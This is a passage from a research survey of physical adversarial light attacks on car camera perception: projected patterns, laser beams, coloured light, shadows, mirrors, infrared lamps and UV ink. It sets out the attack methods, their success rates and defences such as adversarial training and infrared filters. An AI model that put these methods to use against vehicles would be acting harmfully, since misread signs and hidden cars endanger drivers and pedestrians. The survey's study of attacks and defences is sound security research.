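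The team also submitted frames to Google Vision, a commercial image-recognition service whose models are secret. At 120 lux, the patterns for the two detectors hid the sign in every frame tested. At 300 lux they succeeded in 72 and 66 per cent of frames, and at 600 lux in 24 and 17 per cent. The test counted even a stop sign reported with just over 1 per cent confidence as a detection, which made it harder for the attack to succeed.

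The test was lenient in its choice of frames. The team used only those from within 6 metres because Google Vision missed most of the unaltered signs beyond that distance. A driver-assistance system has to find signs much further away, so Google Vision is a poor substitute for one. The result shows that a projection can transfer to a closed model in dim light, but not how often that would happen with the closed models in cars.

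Later projector studies attack general image classifiers and try to make patterns transfer more reliably between classifiers and viewpoints. *CAPAA* optimises one pattern against several classifiers at once, because a pattern built on feedback from one classifier may fail on others. *VIPA* (2026) combines the simulated effect from several camera positions, so that one projection can fool different classifiers from different viewpoints.

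Most light attacks have targeted convolutional networks, an older type of image model, according to *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026). That study uses patches of light against vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### SentiNet and adversarial training

SentiNet is a defence against printed patches. It finds the part of an image that most influenced the classifier, then pastes it onto harmless images. If the classifier then gives those images the same wrong label, the pasted part is probably an adversarial patch. A SLAP pattern covers the whole sign, so its effect isn't concentrated in one small region. It evaded SentiNet in over 95 per cent of frames on average. Randomly resizing and padding the image didn't help either, because the optimisation already allows for changes in size.

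Adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, looked much better. The team retrained the two sign classifiers using simple digital perturbations rather than projections. At 120 lux, this cut SLAP's success rate per frame from nearly 100 to 20.2 per cent for Gtsrb-CNN and from 100 to 0.06 per cent for Lisa-CNN. The paper's claim that the defence stops up to 80 per cent of attacks comes from the Gtsrb-CNN result.

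Accuracy on normal signs fell slightly, from 98.47 to 98.08 per cent for Gtsrb-CNN and from 95.9 to 95.55 per cent for Lisa-CNN. For Gtsrb-CNN, that is still about a quarter more errors.

But adversarial training may not be the reason the projections failed. The team also retrained both classifiers from scratch without adversarial examples, and the same projections succeeded in 0.0 per cent of frames at every light level. Any retraining changes a model's internals, and that alone seems to have been enough to defeat projections computed for the original models. A proper test would compute new projections against the adversarially trained models, and Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker who adapts in this way.

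### OPAD and surfaces that resist projection

A second 2021 attack, OPAD, tries to change an object's label instead of hiding it. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, write the projection model as an explicit formula:

*g* = *V*·*M*(*f*) + *b*.

Here *f* is the colour the computer sends to the projector, and *g* is the colour the camera records. *M* describes the projector's response, which isn't proportional to its input. Each pixel has its own 3-by-3 matrix, *V*, which describes how much of the projected red, green and blue ends up in each of the camera's channels. The last term, *b*, is the contribution of background light.

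OPAD first works out how the recorded image would have to change to fool the classifier. It then works backwards to find a projection that would produce that change within the projector's limits. This method made a classifier mislabel a book as 10 of 15 other things, while an earlier method that applied one colour correction to the whole scene succeeded with three.

The formula also explains why some objects are hard to attack. If a surface is shiny, or already so bright in one colour that the camera's pixels are near their maximum value, the camera records almost the same colour for very different projections, which leaves the attacker few usable colours. OPAD succeeded in 31 of 64 white-box attempts on four objects: all 16 on a cardigan, 8 of 16 on a basketball, 4 of 16 on a mug and 3 of 16 on a teddy bear.

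In an outdoor demonstration, OPAD made a classifier label a real metal stop sign as a 30 speed limit sign. In another test, it produced a 60 speed limit label and still worked after the camera had moved 30 degrees around the sign. The attack failed when the sign was too small in the image and when the camera's sensitivity was high enough to saturate many pixels.

Gnanasambandam and colleagues conclude that the pattern can't be made unnoticeable, because it has to be strong enough to survive these losses. They suggest constantly lighting important objects as a defence. SLAP's results support this: raising the light on the sign from 120 to 600 lux cut the attack's success rate against Mask R-CNN from 97.1 to 0.4 per cent of frames. A brighter projector could restore some of the effect, so lighting signs would make an attack harder without ruling it out.

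### Vehicles and distances

Cars are harder targets than signs because their surfaces curve, which distorts the pattern. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, 2025) models the object's shape as well as its colours. Indoors and in low light, the attack succeeded up to 100 per cent of the time against YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN.

*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) projected camouflage onto 3D-printed model cars, and the detector missed the car in every physical test. The tests took place in near-darkness to maximize the projection's contrast. They are good evidence that the camouflage designs work on solid objects, but they only weakly support the idea that a projector could hide a full-sized car on a lit street.

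A projection can also distort a system's estimate of how far away an object is. Some software makes this estimate from a single camera image, a task called monocular depth estimation. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) describes earlier patterns, designed entirely in computer graphics, that worked less well on real objects because the simulation hadn't fully captured surface reflectance, ambient light and camera noise. The newer method optimises the pattern using a real projector and camera, so the measurements include these effects.

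### Moving the box instead of hiding the object

An object tracker can keep following an object that the detector misses for a few frames. *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate that an attack on the detector alone must succeed in 98 per cent of 60 consecutive frames to defeat a tracker. The paper's attack, AttrackZone, targets the tracker directly.

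The attack works on Siamese trackers, which compare a stored image of an object with the next frame and produce a heatmap of likely matches. The projected pattern shifts the hottest part of the heatmap away from the object, and the tracker's box follows. In a "move-out" attack, the box of the car ahead moves out of the lane, so the software treats the road as clear. In a "move-in" attack, the box of a parked car or a pedestrian moves into the lane, and the car may brake for it.

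The pattern can fall on surfaces other than the tracked object. AttrackZone maps which surfaces in view can display a projection, leaving out areas such as the sky and glass, and then computes a pattern for the rest. It also discards patterns that would move the tracker's box at an implausible speed, because a Kalman filter would correct them. This common filter predicts an object's motion and smooths out sudden jumps.

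On average, 95.5 per cent of attacks moved the box as intended when the team added the patterns digitally to recorded videos, and 91.1 per cent did so in a driving simulator. With a real projector, 89 per cent succeeded using patterns prepared in advance and 80.8 per cent using patterns computed during the drive. Attacks typically took 0.3 to 3 seconds.

The real-world averages come from 27 prepared attacks and 22 live ones, and some of the published percentages don't fit those counts. For example, no whole number of successes in six videos gives 88.3 per cent. The general finding is still believable, but the gap between 89 and 80.8 per cent is weak evidence of a real difference.

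Half of the failures with prepared patterns occurred because other light, such as the tail lights of the car ahead, washed out the projection. The rest occurred because the scene had changed since the team computed the pattern. In successful real-world attacks, the projection covered an average of about 62 per cent of the camera image. Muller and colleagues say that daytime attacks would need a much more powerful projector.

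Whether the attack matters for cars depends on which tracker they use. *ControlLoc* (2024) points out that trackers designed to follow a single object, such as these Siamese ones, have limited use in driving, where software has to follow many objects at once. Muller and colleagues had already noted that some commercial systems extend Siamese tracking to multiple objects, but they left testing this for later work.

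Software designed to remove the projected noise didn't return the box to its proper place, and sometimes it moved boxes when there was no attack. Lidar was more useful because, in the team's example, the tracked object still appeared clearly in the lidar data after its box had moved. A system that compared the two could detect the conflict.

### Slowing the software with false objects

Raymond Muller also led the work on DetStorm, a 2025 projector attack that delays perception. Like the attack by Ma and colleagues, it overloads non-maximum suppression and tracking with false detections. Muller, Song and colleagues designed it to adapt as the scene changes (*Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*).

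DetStorm divides the camera view into zones such as road, wall and car. It has a precomputed pattern for each of 119 surface types and combines the relevant ones into a single projection, which it updates about 29 times a second. The patterns are optimised to produce false boxes with confidence scores high enough to pass the first filter and too little overlap for non-maximum suppression to delete them. In simulated tests, the number of detected objects rose by 506 per cent on average.

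The team carried out 34 attacks in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daytime, using a test vehicle with a human driver. They then replayed the recordings on five processors to measure the delay.

| Processor | Normal processing time | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.17 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.05 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 0.06 s | 1.79 s | 3.0 s |
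| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.6 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

The headline 8.1-second delay comes from the Jetson Nano, a small embedded board. On the two fastest processors, the average delay was under a fifth of a second. The normal times come from a separate set of driving videos, so the increase is approximate.

Muller and colleagues tested the effect of delays by running Autoware, an open-source self-driving system, in a simulator with a stalled car blocking a junction. Delays of 0.27 seconds or more stopped the camera software from detecting the car at all. In clear weather, lidar detected it at the last moment and the self-driving vehicle braked at about 8 metres per second squared, close to a full emergency stop. In rain, the lidar missed it too and the vehicle crashed every time. The average delays on the two fastest processors are below 0.27 seconds, but their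 longest delays exceed it.

DetStorm also needs a lot of surface to project onto. The number of false objects reached only 20 per cent of its peak when 82 per cent of the camera's view was available for projection, and half its peak at 97 per cent. A car facing a garage wall is therefore much more exposed to the attack than one on an open road.

The slowdown didn't transfer to any other detector, not even between different sizes of the same YOLOv5 model. But 63 per cent of the transferred patterns suppressed real objects and their tracks. An attacker who guesses the wrong model may fail to slow the car's software but still hide real objects from it.

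Blurring the image removed more than half of the false objects while keeping at least 70 per cent of the real ones, but it stopped working once the attacker included the blur in the optimisation. Another defence the team tried, PercepGuard, checks whether each object's movement fits its label. It detected the attack, but it can run only after object detection and tracking have finished, which was too late to prevent the crash at the simulated junction.

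## Coloured light, laser beams and shadows that change a label

The projector patterns that hide signs contain many small blocks, each with its own colour, and the attacker usually needs the model's internals to calculate them. Simpler attacks use a single shape, such as a laser beam, a patch of coloured light or a shadow. The attacker varies a few properties of the shape, such as its position, width, colour and strength, until the model gives a wrong label.

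Trial and error works with five or ten numbers, but would take far too long with thousands of separate colours. The attacker only needs to see how confident the model is in the correct label after each attempt, so these are black-box attacks. However, a single shape is so simple that it gives the attacker little control over which wrong label appears. A production car doesn't display its confidence scores, so the attacker would probably have to search on a substitute model.

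### One laser beam

Duan, Mao and colleagues, in *Adversarial Laser Beam* (2021), described a visible beam by four properties: its colour, its layout (the angle and position of the line across the picture), its width and its intensity. Their software simulates the beam by adding its colour to the pixels it crosses. If *x* is the image and *l*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the light added by a beam with properties *θ*, the search looks for the *θ* that minimises

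*f*<sub>*y*</sub>(*x* + *l*<sub>*θ*</sub>),

where *f*<sub>*y*</sub> is the model's confidence in the correct label *y*.

The search starts with a random beam, changes one property by a small step and keeps the change if the model's confidence falls. It can get stuck on a beam that no small step improves, so it restarts from a new random beam, up to 200 times. A single start changed the label of 72.8 per cent of images. Allowing up to 200 starts raised this to 95.1 per cent, with an average of 834 queries to the model.

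The images were 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general collection with categories such as snakes, radios and candles. The classifier, ResNet50, had labelled all of them correctly without the beam. In indoor tests with real laser pointers, every attack on a banana, a conch and a stop sign succeeded, but the objects were against a plain black background. Outdoors, attacks on a stop sign succeeded 77.43 per cent of the time. Duan and colleagues don't give the number of photographs behind that figure, and they acknowledge that the method is still limited in moving scenes.

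Laser beams caused two kinds of error. Sometimes the beam's colour combined with the object to suggest something else, as when a yellow beam turned a king snake into corn. In other cases the beam itself looked like an object. Orange beams raised the share of images with "candle" among the model's top five guesses from 0.19 to 6.21 per cent. A sign classifier has no category for corn or candles, so a beam would have to make one sign look like another.

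### A patch of coloured light

Hu, Shi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Color Projection*, used a projector to cast a patch of one colour. They tuned the patch's location, colour and intensity with particle swarm optimisation, which adjusts many candidate patches at once. It repeatedly moves each candidate's settings toward the best settings tried so far for that candidate and the best tried for any candidate.

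In simulation, the attack changed the labels of 97.6 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet images. With a real projector, it succeeded on all 74 indoor samples and on 82.14 per cent of 112 outdoor samples of a street sign. Hu and colleagues present the outdoor result as an improvement on the laser beam's 77.43 per cent. But with 112 samples the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

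The photographs also fooled seven other classifiers between 91.3 and 100 per cent of the time. Each percentage is a multiple of 1/23, so this test may have used only 23 photographs. The attack transferred less well in simulation, at 53 to 82 per cent. One likely reason is that the simulated patches had four sides and could leave part of the object uncovered, while the real projections covered the whole target.

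These results are weaker evidence about driving than they seem. ImageNet puts all street signs in one category, so the attack succeeds if the model labels a sign as a cab or a mushroom. That doesn't show that a dedicated sign classifier would classify a 30 speed limit sign as an 80.

### How much colour matters

In much of Europe, a red rim on a road sign usually marks a prohibition or a limit, and a blue disc marks an instruction. A classifier can therefore learn to use colour as a shortcut. Blue light on a white sign would then push the classifier toward the wrong group of signs, even though the sign's shape and symbol hadn't changed.

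The camera's colour correction can make this worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Decomposed Hybrid Networks* (2025) describes a standard method that estimates the colour of the light from nearly grey pixels, then rescales the red, green and blue channels separately. This works well for a tint that covers the whole scene. But if a street lamp gives off little blue light and the camera doubles the blue channel to compensate, it also doubles any blue light that an attacker adds to the sign. This follows from the arithmetic, but the attack papers don't measure how large the effect is in practice.

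Correcting the sign's colours separately could help, because its white areas would reveal the tint. A strong tint might still go uncorrected, because it would push those areas outside the range that the method counts as nearly grey.

The colour-projection results suggest that hue only partly explains the attack's success. Magenta, the most effective colour, succeeded on 98.1 per cent of images, but mid-grey, which has no hue, still succeeded on 77.8 per cent. Much of the effect therefore probably comes from lost contrast. Success also rose with strength, from 24.6 per cent of images at the weakest setting to 97.5 per cent at the strongest.

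Some systems hardly use colour. The Mobileye 630 PRO accepted projected signs in every colour tested, so a tint alone would be unlikely to change its reading. *bAdvertisement* reports that one version of Faster R-CNN detected a sign made only by slightly lowering the green value of a grey background. A tint that fools one model may therefore not affect another.

### Shadows on signs

A shadow darkens a sign but leaves its colours almost unchanged. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) checked this on 400 photographs by separating lightness from colour. In shadow, lightness fell to 43 per cent of its normal value on average, while the two colour values stayed at 99 and 90 per cent.

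Their attack darkens a triangle on the sign by multiplying the lightness inside it by a factor *k*. The attacker measures *k* from a real shadow, so the search only has to find six numbers, the coordinates of the triangle's three corners. The search uses the same swarm method as the colour projection.

The targets were Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, the same kinds of sign classifier as in the SLAP tests. With *k* at the typical 0.43, a simulated shadow changed the label of 98.2 per cent of images for Lisa-CNN and 90.5 per cent for Gtsrb-CNN. Paler shadows, with *k* at 0.7, still changed 72.7 and 66.7 per cent of labels, respectively. The team left out images that were already dark. These results are more relevant to cars than the ImageNet ones, because the classifiers mistook one road sign for another.

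For an outdoor test, the team used cardboard to cast a shadow on an American 25 mph sign and filmed 220 frames while moving toward it. The classifier mislabelled the sign in every frame, and in 95.91 per cent of them it labelled the sign 35 mph. A system that takes a majority vote over several frames would therefore also get it wrong. The classifier mislabelled four more signs, filmed indoors with a flashlight as the light source, in 95 to 100 per cent of frames.

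However, the researchers drew the box around the outdoor sign by hand in every frame, so the test skipped the object detector, which would often crop the sign less neatly. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applied the shadow attack to Street View photographs of real signs, and had to outline the sign separately in each image because its shape varies with the camera angle.

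The sun's movement also limits how long a fixed shadow works. In a simulation with eight German speed-limit signs, the wrong readings lasted from tens of seconds to several minutes. The classifier read one 30 km/h sign as 80 for about two minutes, then as 20 for less than a minute, before reading it correctly again. Zhong and colleagues note that an attacker could time the error for rush hour. Because the error is brief, a short delay or a passing cloud would spoil the attack.

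### Sunlight from a mirror

Sunlight washes out projections, but *RFLA* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used the sun as its light source. A mirror reflects sunlight onto the target, while a coloured sheet and a paper cut-out control the patch's colour and shape. An uncovered flat mirror could nearly double the brightness of a sign in direct sun, though a coloured sheet would reduce this gain.

The search varies the position, size, colour, transparency and angles of a simple shape. In simulated tests on six general image classifiers, triangles changed the label of 98 per cent of images on average, and hexagons 99.5 per cent. On 200 images of stop signs, every shape fooled a classifier for German signs every time. The success rate against a classifier for American signs rose from 68.5 per cent with triangles to 97.5 per cent with hexagons.

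The search may matter less than these figures suggest. When the team limited the attack to white triangles, it succeeded on 95.1 per cent of images, but a purely random search still succeeded on 81.5 per cent. The patches could be up to 70 per cent opaque, so many of the images were probably easy to attack.

The physical test used printed copies of six ImageNet pictures, eight colours and a camera 2 metres away. The attack succeeded in 39 of the 48 photographs (81.25 per cent) with sunlight and in 42 with a flashlight. The team also lit a stop sign, which Gtsrb-CNN labelled as a 30 speed limit, a yield sign and roadworks in different photographs. These were selected examples, with no success rate given. Nobody tested the mirror on an approaching car. Wang, Yao and colleagues expect fog and rain to weaken the attack.

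### Bright strips in a shadow

The bright gaps in a shadow on the road can matter more than its dark parts, because lane detectors can mistake them for lane lines. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reports a test in which a Honda Civic followed two strips of sunlight into cardboard barriers. The paper describes each strip by its length, width, angle and distance from the real lane line. A genetic algorithm searches for effective strips by keeping the best candidates, combining them and making small random changes. Half of a candidate's score depends on how much of the strip three lane detectors mark as a line, and the other half depends on how many of the detectors it fools.

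In simulator tests of openpilot, longer strips worked better. The longest had an average success rate of 93.3 per cent, which corresponds to 14 of the 15 combinations of scenario and speed. On a miniature road 1.65 metres long, brighter strips took effect sooner. Openpilot first mistook a strip for a lane line after 63.5 centimetres at 40 lux and after 10 centimetres at 757 lux.

The paper attributes these results to software that removes shadows but preserves bright areas within them. They could be explained just as well by the strip of sunlight resembling lane paint, since both are long bright stripes on a darker road. If that is the cause, changing the shadow removal wouldn't fix much.

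The researchers also tested whether people notice the strips. Viewers of simulated driving videos missed them in 80 per cent of trials on a clear day and 85 per cent on a wet road. Viewers also reported something abnormal in 14 per cent of clear-weather trials with no attack, so the 20 per cent response rate to the strips was only slightly above the false-alarm rate. The simulated car moved at roughly 10 km/h on an empty road, and the viewers weren't driving.

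Coloured light is probably easier to notice. Duan and colleagues concede that their beam may be easier to see than some camouflaged stickers, and rely on switching it on only briefly. Hu and colleagues argue that people in cities are used to coloured light on signs, but they support this with example pictures instead of a test with viewers. If an ADAS only displays the speed limit, a driver who sees a magenta sign has good reason to distrust the reading.

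Ambient light limits the beams and projections too. *Adversarial Laser Spot*, which uses a genetic algorithm to choose laser spots, claims to be the first light-based attack to work in daytime. Attacks that use sunlight avoid this problem but need clear weather.

### Retraining, edge maps and image repair

The most common defence in these papers is a form of adversarial training. Duan's team added random laser beams to the training images, Hu's team added 27 colours of light and Zhong's team added random shadows. In *Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022), Wang, Mayor and colleagues combined shadow training with a fourth image channel, a black-and-white map of the edges in the picture. The map should help because a shadow adds its own edge but leaves many of the sign symbol's outlines intact.

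The success rates below are shares of images in simulation.

| Attack and model | Defence | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser beam, ResNet50 | Random beams in training | 95.1% | 77.2% |
| Colour projection, ResNet50 | Tinted images in training | 97.6% | 78.2% |
| Shadow, Lisa-CNN | Random shadows in training | 98.2% | 59.1% |
| Shadow, Gtsrb-CNN | Random shadows in training | 90.5% | 74.4% |
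| Shadow, Gtsrb-CNN | Shadow training and edge maps | 90.5% | 22.0% |

In each case the attacker could search again after the defence was in place, which is a harder test than the one used for SLAP's adversarial training. The retrained colour model classified over 90 per cent of ready-made tinted images correctly, but a new search still made it misclassify 78.2 per cent of images.

Fang and colleagues list gaps in the training data as one proposed cause of adversarial examples. The partial success of retraining is consistent with that. Random examples don't fill the gaps well, though, because few of them resemble the worst case an attacker would look for. Duan's and Zhong's teams used random examples because searching for the worst case at every training step would take too much computation.

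The retraining reduced accuracy very little. Random beams raised ResNet50's accuracy on normal images from 78.19 to 78.40 per cent, and random shadows lowered the sign classifiers' accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Edge maps lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Even so, Wang, Mayor and colleagues call their defence insufficient for a task as critical as sign recognition.

Simple image filters were less effective. The mirror attack still had a success rate of 64.4 per cent after JPEG compression and 75 per cent after blurring, probably because both filters remove fine detail and the attack's triangles are large areas of one colour. Blurring and added noise had almost no effect on the false lane lines. The most severe JPEG compression removed 39 to 45 per cent of the lines, but it visibly damaged the rest of the picture.

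*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) presents SafeSign, a system designed to repair the image before it reaches the classifier, so a carmaker wouldn't have to retrain the classifier. SafeSign combines several pictures of a sign to reconstruct what the sign should look like. In tests with infrared, laser, shadow and projector attacks, it improved the accuracy of three recognition models by 54.8 per cent on average.

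SafeSign was trained on computer-generated damage, using groups of random images of the same type of sign. A car would instead receive successive frames of one sign under the same light. If the light hides the same part of the sign in every frame, the extra frames add much less information, so the repair may work less well on the road.

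## Infrared and ultraviolet attacks that people cannot see

An attentive driver might notice a magenta sign or an odd bright strip on the road. If the car's camera has no infrared cut-off filter, an attacker can avoid being noticed by using near-infrared light, which changes how the sign looks to the camera but not to the driver.

### Why a camera records near-infrared light

A silicon pixel detects light when a photon frees an electron, which takes about 1.1 electronvolts. Every photon with a wavelength below roughly 1,100 nanometres carries at least that much energy. The eye's sensitivity drops steeply beyond 700 nanometres. In 2021, Wang, Yao and colleagues (not the team that studied the mirror attack) tested 200 people for *I Can See the Light*. Seven could see some light beyond 780 nanometres, and none could see any beyond 900.

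The red, green and blue filters above the pixels let some near-infrared light through, and the pixels register it as if it were visible light. An infrared lamp therefore raises all three channels, but not equally. If green rises least, the lamp looks magenta. Depending on the sensor and the wavelength, it can also look red, purple or orange. Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Reflections*, found that the blue channel rose most in one camera, while Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, found that the red channel rose most in another.

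Some car cameras lack an infrared cut-off filter because near-infrared light is useful at night. Light from halogen headlights and the moon includes it, and the extra light allows shorter exposures. According to Wang and colleagues, Tesla's front and side cameras also replace some of the usual colour filters with clear ones, which let in more light but reduce colour accuracy.

### False traffic lights and vehicles on a Tesla

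Of the four teams that used infrared light against ordinary cameras, only Wang and colleagues tested a production car's own software. They mainly aimed to create false objects. They put infrared LEDs in a small model traffic light, which looked unlit to people. A Tesla Model 3 displayed it as a red light from up to about 10 metres away, and with the strongest lamp the car also displayed a stop line.

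The paper gives no success rate, and it describes what the car displayed, not whether it braked. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so it couldn't stop in time for such a light, though it might brake hard. The team couldn't modify a real traffic light, so it's unclear what the car would do if a real green lamp were lit beside the infrared one.

The Model 3 combines images from three forward cameras. In another test, the team blinded two of them with infrared light and flew a drone carrying infrared LEDs in front of the third. The dashboard showed two vehicles and a pedestrian, although there was only one vehicle ahead. The researchers think the software mistook the LEDs for tail lights. The car warned the driver only when all three cameras were blinded. An earlier warning would have exposed the attack, but it would probably also appear often in low sun.

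The team also attacked the way a car works out its own position. In an indoor car park, where satellite navigation is weak, a car can do this by tracking how distinctive points move between camera frames. The researchers installed 74 blinking infrared LEDs in a car park and drove a research car through it at 4 to 5 mph (6 to 8 km/h). The software used the LEDs as reference points but kept matching one with another because they looked alike. The path it calculated had gaps and at one point led into the sky.

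### Infrared laser light reflected off signs

An attacker who shines a lamp into a moving car's camera has to keep the lamp pointed at the car. Sato and colleagues avoided this by aiming an infrared laser at a traffic sign instead. They counted the attack as a success if the model mislabeled the sign or missed it.

A laser beam spreads very little, so even a weak one can light a small patch of a distant sign. The sign's slightly rough surface scatters the light into waves that reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. The camera can record the resulting bright, grainy patch, called speckle, from many angles. The researchers simulated this patch on images of the sign and searched for a version that lowered the model's confidence. The search required the model's confidence scores but not access to its internals.

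In indoor tests with the camera 3 metres from a real stop sign or 25 mph sign, the attack succeeded every time with all four cameras. Two were automotive models, and the team had removed the cut-off filter from one of these. In a separate test, the laser worked from 25 metres away, but not from further. Outdoors, with the camera in a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h, the success rate was at least 80.5 per cent.

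The attacker has less control over which error occurs. For the camera the team used to build the simulation, the simulated and real errors matched 92.5 per cent of the time on average. For two other cameras, the simulation never predicted the right error for the speed-limit sign, because those cameras showed infrared light in a different colour. Images from both cameras still fooled the model every time.

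As in the shadow experiments, the researchers cropped the signs by hand for the classifier tests, so those tests skipped the object detector.

### Choosing which wrong sign the model reads

A model that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit is more dangerous than one that misclassifies it as "no parking", so Zimmer and colleagues tried to produce particular wrong labels. They shone an infrared lamp through a patterned film that blocked some of the light, which left small squares of the sign in their normal colours while the rest shifted toward red.

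The team predicted the shift with a simple formula:

*I*<sub>*c*</sub> = *V*<sub>*c*</sub> + *ρ*<sub>*c*</sub>*V*<sub>*r*</sub>.

Here *V*<sub>*c*</sub> is the brightness of colour channel *c* without the lamp, *V*<sub>*r*</sub> is the brightness of the red channel, and *I*<sub>*c*</sub> is the result with the lamp on. The factor *ρ*<sub>*c*</sub> comes from measurements and falls as the surroundings get brighter. A random search moved the squares and kept each change that brought the model closer to the chosen label.

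In simulation, the attack's success rate fell sharply between 2,000 and 4,000 lux. The attack made a classifier read other German speed limits as 20 km/h in 96.1 per cent of images at 10 lux, 92.5 per cent at 2,000 lux and 41.1 per cent at 4,000 lux. It made the classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit less often, in 76.4, 69.2 and 15.1 per cent of images at the same three light levels.

For the physical tests, the team made ten patterns for each of five goals. Four of the goals were to change a sign's label, and the fifth was to hide the sign from a detector. All the patterns worked indoors. Outdoors, nine of the ten patterns meant to make the model read a lower speed limit worked, as did eight of the ten meant to make it read a higher one and all the patterns for the other three goals. In video from a car driving past at 30 km/h, the patterns caused the intended error in 84.4 to 98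 per cent of frames, depending on the goal.

Zimmer and colleagues say their attack works in bright conditions, but the light level in their physical tests averaged about 1,000 lux, which is bright for a room but far dimmer than a sunny road. The results don't cover ordinary daylight, though a stronger lamp would extend the range. The lamp also stood close to the sign, where a passer-by might notice it.

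According to the paper, an attacker doesn't need access to the car's own model, because patterns made for one model also work on others. Between sign classifiers, 56 to 77 per cent of attacks transferred. However, the test counted any wrong label as a success, so it doesn't show that an attacker could choose which error a car makes without knowing its software.

### A rotating display for dusk and night

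Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026), in *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, mounted a spinning bar of infrared LEDs in front of a sign to change the label that a perception system gives it. Advertisers use similar devices with visible light, because a fast-moving row of lamps looks like a solid picture. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it off remotely, so the display could target one car but not the next.

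A camera captures the whole pattern only if the exposure lasts at least one full rotation:

*t*<sub>exp</sub> ≥ 1/*f*<sub>rot</sub>,

where *t*<sub>exp</sub> is the exposure time and *f*<sub>rot</sub> is the number of rotations per second. Suppose the display turns 50 times a second. One rotation takes 20 milliseconds, so a camera with a 1-millisecond exposure in daylight would record only a twentieth of it, and the pattern would shrink to a thin slice. Spinning the display fast enough for daylight would take an extremely fast motor. In dim light the camera uses longer exposures, so the attack is practical only around dusk and at night.

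The team tested 12 models with a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign, at distances of 5 to 20 metres. They chose the display's position using ResNet-50 and the smaller of two ConvNeXt models, then tested the same position on the other models. The table shows, for each of seven models, the share of frames in which it got the stop sign wrong when the display showed a full circle.

| Model | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
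|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small | 40.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ViT-32 | 0% | 95.1% | 100% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 0% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11 | 0% | 43.8% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt base | 0% | 0% | 0.03% | 13.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

YOLO11 and Faster R-CNN are object detectors, and the other five are sign classifiers trained on German signs. The results for the two most resistant models show that an attack doesn't always transfer, even between closely related models such as the two versions of ConvNeXt.

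Most of the models recovered by the time the camera was 5 metres from the stop sign. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in about a third of a second, far too little time to stop. A late reading matters less for a speed limit sign, because the car can still adopt the correct limit as it passes.

At night, with headlights on the sign, the attack was generally stronger at close range. ResNet-50 misread the 30 km/h sign in every frame at 5 metres, compared with 3.3 per cent of frames in the earlier indoor test. But when the display showed two separate segments instead of a circle, ConvNeXt small misread the stop sign in only 0.2 per cent of frames at 15 metres. The team attributes this to an exposure that, even at night, was shorter than one rotation.

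The moving test took place in an indoor car park at up to 10 km/h. Over five runs, seven classifiers misread the speed-limit sign in 23 to 98 per cent of frames. The researchers say the spinning blades look transparent when the LEDs are off, but they support this with photographs rather than a test with drivers.

### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

In *ITPATCH*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) painted a pattern on the sign in fluorescent ink, which is transparent under normal light, then used an ultraviolet lamp to make it glow. When a molecule of the ink absorbs an ultraviolet photon, it loses some of the energy within nanoseconds and emits the rest as a new photon, which has less energy and therefore a longer wavelength. For example, a molecule might absorb ultraviolet light at 350 nanometres (3.5 electronvolts) and emit green light at 500 nanometres (2.5 electronvolts).

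The team tested the attack on ten sign-recognition models in low light, trying to hide, create or alter signs. Creating and altering succeeded at least 98.31 per cent of the time, and hiding at least 87.81 per cent. Five common defences hardly helped, and the attack still succeeded at least 96.72 per cent of the time.

The ink and the ultraviolet lamp are hard to see, but the ink's glow is visible light. An infrared cut-off filter therefore can't block it, and a driver who looks at the sign while the lamp is on could see the pattern. The attack is hidden until someone turns on the lamp. It also requires physical access to the sign and leaves ink there, which a road crew could find with an ultraviolet lamp.

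### What a cut-off filter stops and what it costs

Kühr and colleagues tested the most direct defence, a cut-off filter, by photographing their rotating display with and without it, using the same type of sensor. Two classifiers misread the sign in every image taken without the filter. The filter removed the display from the image, and both classifiers then read every sign correctly.

The infrared filter forces an attacker to use visible light, which may be no harder than using infrared. A version of the display with visible LEDs fooled a classifier in every frame at all four distances when it showed a blue, cyan or magenta circle, though a driver could at least see those circles. Khan and colleagues also warn that a very strong infrared source might get some light through a filter.

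Wang and colleagues object that filters are expensive, estimating the price at $100 to $150 for a camera that costs about $1,000. A carmaker would probably pay far less, since even cheap phones contain such filters. Fitting them to cars already on the road would cost much more.

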